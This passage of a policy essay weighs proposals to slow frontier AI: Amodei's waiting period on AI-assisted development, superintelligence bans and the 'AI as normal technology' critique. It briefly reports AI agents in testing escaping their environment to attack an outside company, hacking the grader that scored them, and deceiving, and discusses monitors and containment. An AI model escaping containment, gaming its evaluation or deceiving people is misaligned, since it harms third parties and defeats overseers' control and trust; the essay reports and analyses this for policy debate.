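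Amodei gives two reasons for the change. The first is that he has seen progress accelerate since about the summer as AI helps to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident. It did little damage, but he thinks an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could have been catastrophic. He worries that, at the current rate of progress, such a swarm could within 6–12 months take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at those dates. Faster progress adds to the risk because it leaves less time to fix the misalignment before more capable agents have it.

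His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Working inside each frontier company, they check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei writes that some of this is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
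3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because the other steps depend on them. A company can't rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless someone it trusts can observe the rival from the inside. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up. That seems right about Amodei's first step taken alone. An evaluator can discover that a company has broken its promise, which is useful, but can't make the company stop.

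### The speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei asked for legal force in Part 2, on 30 November. He proposed five principles for US legislation, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents.
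2. The government or licensed third parties test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The second principle fixes the gap in Amodei's June plan, which covered only releases, and partly answers Karpf. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two further conditions and strongly agrees with both: that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that complies with the federal law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

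The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei doesn't want to ban recursive self-improvement outright, because companies have practised a weak form of it for years, for example by having AI write code that filters training data. In what he calls full recursive self-improvement, each model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. AI can't do this yet, but he thinks it may be able to soon and that any company would be unwise to allow it. Lawmakers have to draw a line somewhere between the two, which is hard to do by type of work because the same model may do both mundane and dangerous work.

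Amodei instead proposes regulating when a company uses a model. The mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the proposal in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Once a company has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

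How much would this slow things down? Suppose the next generation would take R days to develop with the older model's help, and the new model makes development s times as fast. Without a waiting period, the next generation takes R/s days. With a wait of W days, the company does W days of work at the old speed and the rest at the new one, which takes

W + (R − W)/s

days. Subtracting R/s gives the delay:

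D = W × (1 − 1/s)

This holds if W is shorter than R. Otherwise, the company finishes the next generation with its older model before the wait ends.

| How much the new model speeds up development (s) | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |
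| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The 14-day column reflects a wait that Anthropic has adopted on its own, as an experiment it may extend. The company's safety and security teams can use a new model immediately.

Today the delay would probably be near the top of the table. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That finding compares progress with AI's help to progress without it, and the gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller. So Anthropic's wait may currently set it back less than a week per generation.

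The rule is attractive because it is a small burden while AI's contribution is modest and a larger one as self-improvement takes off. It also limits how quickly a chain of models can grow when each one helps to build the next. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, such a chain could add four to six models a year, compared with 26 under a 14-day wait. People who expect an explosion of capability and people who don't could both accept the rule, for much the same reason that they could accept safety requirements that start automatically at certain milestones.

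It would also be easy to get around. A company could release many small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, unless the agency compared each one with a fixed earlier model. It could also label capability work as safety work. Pachocki's essay suggests that this wouldn't always be done in bad faith. He points out that progress on alignment has been closely intertwined with general progress in AI, for example in the training from human feedback that made early AI assistants possible. Someone, probably the embedded evaluators, would have to judge which experiments count as safety work, and would need to see how staff use the models day to day.

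### What the other chiefs said

The response to Amodei's September essay was fast. The four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collects statements from their chiefs and others, who seem to agree less than those endorsements suggest.

Sam Altman of OpenAI said that progress would still be rapid, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be". He said that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs, and that "pacing will be well worth this cost". He also promised outside evaluators the same kind of access that Anthropic had promised. Altman, then, sees slower progress as a result of companies doing their safety work properly. Amodei also wants that work done properly, but his waiting period would slow a company down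 even if it had finished its tests early. Days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, had gone somewhat further than Altman, writing that the company would press for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Altman's November proposal would limit capability rather than speed.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, reposted the essay, writing "Dario is right". But in an interview that summer, he had doubted that government officials who don't build frontier AI could judge whether a model is fit for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have an incentive to keep one another honest. But competitors may also want to exaggerate a rival's faults and learn from its unreleased work, which is a reason to prefer Amodei's independent evaluators.

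Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". Earlier in the year he had published a framework for testing AI, under which an industry-funded standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, would develop tests in areas relevant to national security. Adopting the whole framework would not commit anyone to a particular speed of development.

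None of these September endorsements covers the waiting period, because Amodei didn't propose it until eleven weeks later.

Other chief executives disagreed publicly. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that every company already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safety requires, since it could face significant liability for harm. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the employees' letter seven weeks earlier. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that market forces were enough and that "we don't need any new laws". Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a middle position. He welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies to control the effort.

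The main disagreement is that Zuckerberg thinks a company can act on its own incentive to be safe, while the employees think a company that slows down alone mostly gives the lead to a less careful rival. They think each company therefore moves faster than it would choose to if the others slowed down too.

### Would companies spend the extra time on safety?

The weakest step in the argument for pacing is the assumption that companies would use the time well. Amodei writes that the question about a pause in 2023 was always what developers would do with the extra time, and he thinks nobody had a good answer. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in revealing ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.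 He believes that if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

That claim has two conditions, one of which is gaining a year or two. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, which he finds absurdly little. On the same assumption, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 360 to 540 days, or about a year to a year and a half. But these are upper limits, since they assume that companies make no progress while they wait. If each new model doubles the speed of development, the gain is only half as large by the formula above, between six and nine months. Häggström also thinks that six generations may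 be a gross overestimate. So the waiting period probably wouldn't provide enough time by itself, and Amodei's plan depends on the agency extending it or on the capability thresholds in his fifth principle.

Anthropic provides the best evidence of how companies would use the extra time. It has postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to making models safer and more secure. More than 100 others are now following, including several of the company's most senior capability leads. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

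The staff moves are the most convincing part, because a researcher who works on alignment all day isn't making the next model more capable. Anthropic's other figure is harder to interpret. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He gave no breakdown by severity, and fixing security flaws doesn't make a model better aligned. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of the flaws, so the company might have fixed many of them without any delay. All of this is also Anthropic's account of itself, and it has always presented itself as the cautious company. A company that slowed down only because the law required it might spend the time differently.

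Postponing a training run doesn't stop capability research either. The remaining capability staff can spend six weeks improving the run's design, while algorithms and chips keep improving elsewhere. At the growth rates Bengio, Hinton and colleagues used in 2023, a company that waited six weeks and then spent the same money would get about 16% more effective compute. Some of the time gained is therefore lost once training starts.

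Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his own view. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them about those of 2026, the same may be true of the models of 2026 and superintelligence. He could answer that deception, cheating and unauthorised attacks have now appeared, and that researchers can study these long before they understand every later danger. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to slow down now rather than in 2023, but it doesn't show that a year or two is enough.

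Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI's help on safety research. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risks very small. There is little evidence for any estimate of how long alignment will take, whether a year or a decade. The difference matters for policy because companies might gain a year through waiting periods and staff transfers, but would need something much closer to a prohibition to gain ten.

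*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint on capability from progress on safety and from the ability to evaluate risk. This distinction helps show that, of Amodei's proposals, the waiting period depends most on good intentions, because it ends after a set number of days whether or not anyone has learned anything. Amodei's fifth principle would create a much better incentive by holding a company below a capability threshold until its safety and security had improved, so a company that wasted the time would wait longer. But this works only if evaluators can tell whether a model's alignment has improved, and Pachocki reports that OpenAI's main tool for checking this is becoming less reliable.

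## Why some want superintelligence prohibited until it is shown to be safe

Amodei's capability thresholds work only if an evaluator can tell whether a more capable model is safe enough to build. People who want superintelligence prohibited think nobody can judge that for a system much more capable than its makers, because nobody yet knows how to control one. If they are right, pacing only delays the problem, and regulators have no safety test to use.

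The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, takes this view furthest. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe".

People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures. Aircraft became safe over decades, largely because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed the cause. This works as long as people survive the failures and can still change the design. Supporters of a prohibition argue that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might stop its makers from correcting it, so they might get only one attempt, using methods tested only on weaker systems. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who doesn't advocate a ban, concedes that there is no good theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike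 its training.

MIRI's conclusion is stronger than this argument alone can support. Not knowing how to control a system is a reason to be very unsure what it would do, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is more likely than not. People could still support prohibition without being as confident as MIRI. No regulator would license an airliner with a 10% chance of crashing on its first flight, so someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, or even 1%, could support the same ban.

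### The 2025 statement and its two conditions

The best-known version of the demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place until there is:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
2. "strong public buy-in"

The signers come from across the political spectrum. Besides the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Hardin lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The retired admiral Mike Mullen signed, as did Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, two evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI. Most of these people have no special knowledge of AI, so their signatures are better evidence about public opinion than about the technical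 risk.

More than 15,000 people had signed the statement by the evening of the launch, according to the Future of Life Institute. The statement's page showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, possibly because that count is more recent.

Not all the signers expect the ban to end. Bengio discusses how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and wants scientists first to work out how to design systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which would mean that nobody could ever meet the first condition for lifting the ban.

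The second condition is about consent. Even a superintelligence that did exactly what its owners wanted could leave most people without work or political influence. The statement's preamble lists economic obsolescence and loss of freedom among the concerns. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Institute, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK".

The Institute polled 2,000 US adults and released the results with the statement. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. With 2,000 respondents, random sampling error on the 64% is only about two percentage points, so the wording of the question matters more. The Institute's summaries differ on that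 wording. The standard in the press release is scientific agreement, while in another summary it is that superhuman AI be "proven" safe, which is stricter. The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, also claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100%, which would count everyone who was undecided as an opponent.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a newer poll of 1,004 likely US voters, taken that February. More than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI, rejected "fast-and-loose development" and wanted companies held accountable for harm. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, a format that tends to produce large majorities when one statement sounds reckless. The headline results also concern oversight and accountability, which most opponents of a ban support. The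 2025 poll is therefore still the better evidence on prohibition. It suggests that strong public buy-in doesn't exist today, at least in the United States, but gives little idea of what would create it.

### Who has to prove what

For many products, a regulator needs evidence of harm before it can stop a sale. A drug manufacturer, however, has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The statement would also put the burden of proof on developers, but before they even build the system. This makes sense if a system could do harm before its release, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did during testing in 2026.

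The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that well-informed estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 0.1% to 30%, and that the public would accept a chance of up to 0.5%. Nobody could show whether the true figure was above or below that limit, so even if everyone agreed about the evidence, the decision would depend on who had to prove their case. The developer would go ahead if critics had to prove danger, and wait if it had to prove safety.

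Russell argues that developers should have to show the technology is safe because they themselves warn that it has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Developers also have the models, data and money to study whether it is safe, and they stand to profit if it is shown to be.

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) approvingly quotes Aguirre's suggested wording for a rule of this kind. Companies could continue to develop narrow tools, as well as systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. Before building anything with a greater combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy, a developer would have to "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that it has sufficient alignment, control and oversight.

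Prohibiting superintelligence until it is shown to be safe is close to Amodei's fifth principle, on capability thresholds. The main disagreement is whether any company could meet the standard soon. Amodei expects careful companies to keep meeting it as development continues, while supporters of prohibition expect nobody to meet it for a long time, so for them the same kind of rule amounts to a ban.

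### Two ways to write a ban

A ban on superintelligence has to take effect before superintelligence exists. Developers can't reliably predict what a training run will produce, so by the time tests identified a model as superintelligent, its developer would already have broken the law. Drafters therefore restrict something earlier. MIRI's researchers chose the inputs to AI development, and two members of Congress chose a list of warning signs.

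Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition around the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. Its members would limit the scale of training, which they would measure by the number of arithmetic operations. That number is fairly easy to estimate:

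operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use × seconds

For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Hiding that much hardware for a month is hard, but that doesn't settle how well rival states could check on each other.

A limit on scale weakens as algorithms improve. At the 2.5-fold yearly improvement that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues estimated in 2023, a developer who stayed exactly at the limit would have the equivalent of about 16 times as much compute after three years and almost 100 times as much after five. This is presumably one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous research. Restricting research is much more intrusive, because a better training method can start as an idea in one person's head, while a data centre is a large building that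 uses a lot of electricity.

The second approach is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Sanders compared AI development to a race towards a cliff, where the right response is to "hit the brakes", as Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports. The bill has three main parts:

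- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** This means a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
- **A ban on "precursor" traits.** The bill lists six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and one is enough to make a system illegal.
- **A temporary pause on advanced AI.** It covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, and lasts until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies that build or sell such systems would then need a charter from the department.

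Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) describes two precursor traits: the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Under the proposed ban, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

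*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would set a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, and the United States would pursue agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

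Several employees of AI companies support the bill. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Fortune considered the bill unlikely to pass Congress, and by November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. UK legislators have also tried to ban superintelligence, with support from the campaign group ControlAI, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

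On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and, like Russell, cite the company leaders' own warnings. Without a statute that defines superintelligence, a judge would have to decide where dangerous development begins.

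### Where to draw the line

A legal definition of superintelligence has to specify which humans a system must beat, at which tasks, and by how much. The bill's sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while the bill covers only those that exceed it in most of them. Even the narrower definition could apply years earlier if "human" means an average adult than if it means the best expert in each field. Marcus, who supports an AI agency and might accept a pause of several years, calls the bill naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI against humans.

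The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, according to Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone could prove a system was superintelligent, it might be too late to act. This is a good reply where a regulator decides in advance, but it is less convincing for a criminal law. An engineer who could go to prison for 20 years needs to know beforehand what is illegal, and Reason points out that the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Drafters could fix much of this by punishing people for building without the department's approval, an offense that is easy to define, instead of for building something that meets a vague definition.

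The precursor traits are a bigger problem. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both are listed traits, so by the sponsors' own description the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. These skills are also often useful. Claude Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities for defenders to repair because it was good at hacking. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, argues more broadly that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families.

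Casar replies that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. The Future of Life Institute says people can get the benefits from controllable tools built for specific problems in health, energy and education. That may be true of some benefits, but Mythos Preview's ability to find vulnerabilities came from a general-purpose model. The department could order a company to remove a dangerous capability, but it would be hard to remove a model's skill at attacking software without making it worse at defending software.

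This objection largely succeeds against the Act as written, but it is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would keep current applications available. Aguirre's wording would allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier, but it could still hold back useful new general-purpose models near it. Under any ban, a lower threshold prohibits more useful systems, while a higher one may take effect only after someone has built something dangerous.

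### Who decides that it is safe

The statement doesn't specify which scientists count towards a "broad scientific consensus", how many of them have to agree, or how small a risk would count as safe. A threshold of 90%, as at Asilomar, would let a minority of just over 10% keep the ban in place, while a simple majority would let developers go ahead even if almost half of the experts expected disaster.

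Supporters can reply that the statement was not meant as the text of a law. According to its preamble, it aims to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Governments have also acted on scientific consensus without a formal test for it, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But scientists then agreed that existing chemicals were harmful, whereas they would now have to agree that superintelligence will be safe before anyone has built it.

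Testing alone is unlikely to persuade them. If a system passes n independent trials without a single failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below roughly

3/n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Each trial would have to resemble the real situation, including a system able to overpower its evaluators, and nobody could run such a trial safely. A consensus on safety would therefore have to rest on a theory that explains why a design stays safe as it becomes more capable. Bengio seems to have something like this in mind when he asks for systems that are "fundamentally incapable" of harm, although no powerful technology has met that standard if it is read literally.

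The independent authority Aguirre proposes is a partial solution because, unlike a loose community of scientists, a named body with published criteria can reach a decision. It would still have to choose an acceptable level of risk. Public buy-in is easier to measure, through elections, referendums or repeated polls, but the statement doesn't set a threshold for that either, or specify whether Americans alone could consent to something that would affect everyone.

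### Whether the ban would ever end

Marcus mainly objects that only an act of Congress could lift the Act's ban on superintelligence. That makes the Act stricter than the 2025 statement, which names the conditions for lifting its prohibition. A permanent ban gives companies little reason to work out how to build superintelligence safely, since they couldn't use the answer. Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording partly because it rewards a company that meets the standard. He also objects that the United States would be acting alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, welcomed the attention to superintelligence but declined to endorse the bill and called for a more measured approach.

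The temporary pause could also last a long time, because it ends only when the new department is fully staffed. A hostile administration or a Congress unwilling to fund the department could extend it by leaving posts empty. The EU's much smaller AI Office was short of staff years after legislators began work on its law. An administration that favoured the companies could instead end the pause quickly with weak rules.

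A simple comparison helps to show when a ban should end. Another year of prohibition is worthwhile if

d × V > b

where d is how much that year reduces the chance of catastrophe, V is the value of everything a catastrophe would destroy, and b is the value of having safe superintelligence a year sooner. If V is 1,000 times b, another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk by more than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares about many future generations will set V very high, and will accept a long ban for a small reduction in risk. But if research stalls and d falls to zero, the ban only has costs, however large V is. (Unless people doubt that superintelligence is worth having at all, as some signers do.)

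The case for a long ban therefore depends on whether researchers can make progress on safety while it lasts. The MIRI draft would let them keep studying today's models, which misbehave in plenty of ways they can learn from. But the Sanders–Casar bill would forbid anyone to possess a system with a precursor trait, so unless it exempts research, it would take away the models that safety researchers most need to examine. Better drafting could fix that. It is harder to know whether studying today's models would ever teach researchers enough about superintelligence to lift the ban, and supporters of prohibition have no more evidence on this than Amodei has for his year or two.

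## Why critics think the urgency is misplaced

Supporters of pacing and of a ban both build policy around superintelligence, which some critics think is the wrong target. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe people can keep control of very capable AI by fairly ordinary means. Yann LeCun believes today's methods won't lead to human-like intelligence, let alone anything beyond it. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors object that talk of hypothetical machines draws attention away from harm companies are already doing. An older objection is that people can't write good rules for a technology until they know what it is like.

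### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" is compatible with enormous effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely.

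Narayanan and Kapoor dispute a chain of reasoning in which AI becomes more capable, capability gives it power (the ability to change its environment), and people then lose control of it. Those who worry about superintelligence usually assume that capability will lead to power, and hope that alignment will make powerful AI behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable AI from gaining power. For example, an AI that could plan a perfect bank fraud still couldn't move any money without access to the accounts.

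Engineers already have many ways to limit the power of software. They can give a program only the access it needs for its task, install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit, and make its actions reversible. They can also use a simpler, more reliable system to monitor a more capable one. None of this requires solving alignment for all future systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided humans, since people will have AI too. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing to the machine. Many tasks have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome, as with predicting the weather a year ahead, and they believe people are already close to it in many areas. They predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people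 to act against their own interests.

Those predictions are useful but hard to score. The essay doesn't specify how large a lead would be "meaningful". It also discounts experiments in which AI persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. By that standard, even an AI much better than professional fundraisers wouldn't clearly refute the prediction.

The Hugging Face break-in is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company while they were still in testing. Amodei adds that agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Narayanan and Kapoor had located the risks mainly in deployment, not development, because they expected organisations to try out AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. They argued that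 a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips quickly would fail at that stage, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

This is evidence against the claim that early testing is a safe place to discover bad behaviour, but much weaker evidence against the proposed remedy. The agents could do harm because they escaped their test environment, which tight access controls are meant to prevent, and the damage was small. So the disagreement is about whether such controls will still hold against much more capable agents. *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), an October interview with Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show, presents him as still holding that past revolutionary technologies provide a road map for AI.

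### Why a better model doesn't quickly change the economy

The other half of the normal-technology view is that each stage in a technology's development and adoption has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and organisations slowly change how they work to get the full benefit.

Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came when they reorganised the factory floor around the production line and hired and trained workers differently, which took about 40 years.

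The stages of developing and deploying AI can be slow too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and feedback, but that took over two decades because nobody could let them crash millions of times. Hospitals used a sepsis-prediction tool that had done well in its developer's tests, but it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly learned to detect that a doctor had noticed the sepsis.

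Adoption figures can also overstate how heavily people use AI. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

The critics' case has so far been most successful on AI's economic effects. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that even Derek Thompson, a journalist who disagrees with them about safety, accepts this part of their case. Thompson found ordinary GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation.

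Narayanan gave two explanations in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). The first is that AI mostly reduces the work in one part of a job. Writing and debugging code was perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result, has not shrunk.

The second is reliability. Suppose an agent scores 70% on a test. It might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can simply assign it those. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case it would get through five tasks in a row only

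0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

of the time. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score. Narayanan's team measured the difference, among other things, for models released over about two years. Accuracy shot up, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

But slow adoption across the economy doesn't resolve Jakub Pachocki and Dario Amodei's concern, because the usual limits on adoption are probably weakest inside frontier AI companies. These companies can use a new model in their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to reorganise. They know the technology better than anyone, control their own working practices, and do much of their work on computers, where experiments are cheap.

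Narayanan took seriously the possibility of a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and said his framework holds "unless and until" one occurs. He wasn't very worried because he thought self-improvement in a lab wouldn't automatically produce human-like AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence. A cure for cancer, for example, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also expected self-improvement to work best on things a computer can check, such as a model's speed, and much less well on creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an essay from August reporting early evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

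The claim about creativity is now much harder to defend. Narayanan said in July that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human discoveries. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) similarly said in August that models were nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had found with Claude. Narayanan can fairly point out that mathematics is the most checkable subject, and he had described his ideas about creativity as hypotheses that needed testing. But he now needs the narrower claim that AI can't have important new ideas where checking is difficult.

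Even if the economic forecast holds, it may not show that AI is normal. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects, at least at first, don't make a technology continuous with earlier ones, though it finds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct. In a 2026 lecture published on the site of his newsletter, Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly said that people can't treat AI as normal if it advances as much as he expects. Much of this dispute is about the forecast rather than the meaning of "normal".

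### Resilience in place of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI.

Phishing shows why critics prefer to put defences outside the model. When a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or theft, because the harmful part of the plan is elsewhere. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest customers. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff work regardless of who wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences would be screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

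Critics have a good precedent in cybersecurity. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools, often with better access to the systems, and software became safer.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their May essay that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from cyberattacks. An attacker can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may take years to fix its computers. They say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, partly because it requires money, legislation and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government isn't known for doing well.

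The biggest practical weakness of Kapoor and Narayanan's position is that it works only if a slow government becomes competent, which isn't obviously easier to achieve than regulating a few companies. They reply that restriction would gain at most a few months, because openly available models are only that far behind the frontier, so governments will need the defences anyway. That seems right for misuse. But a few months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair the most important systems first, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could help in this way.

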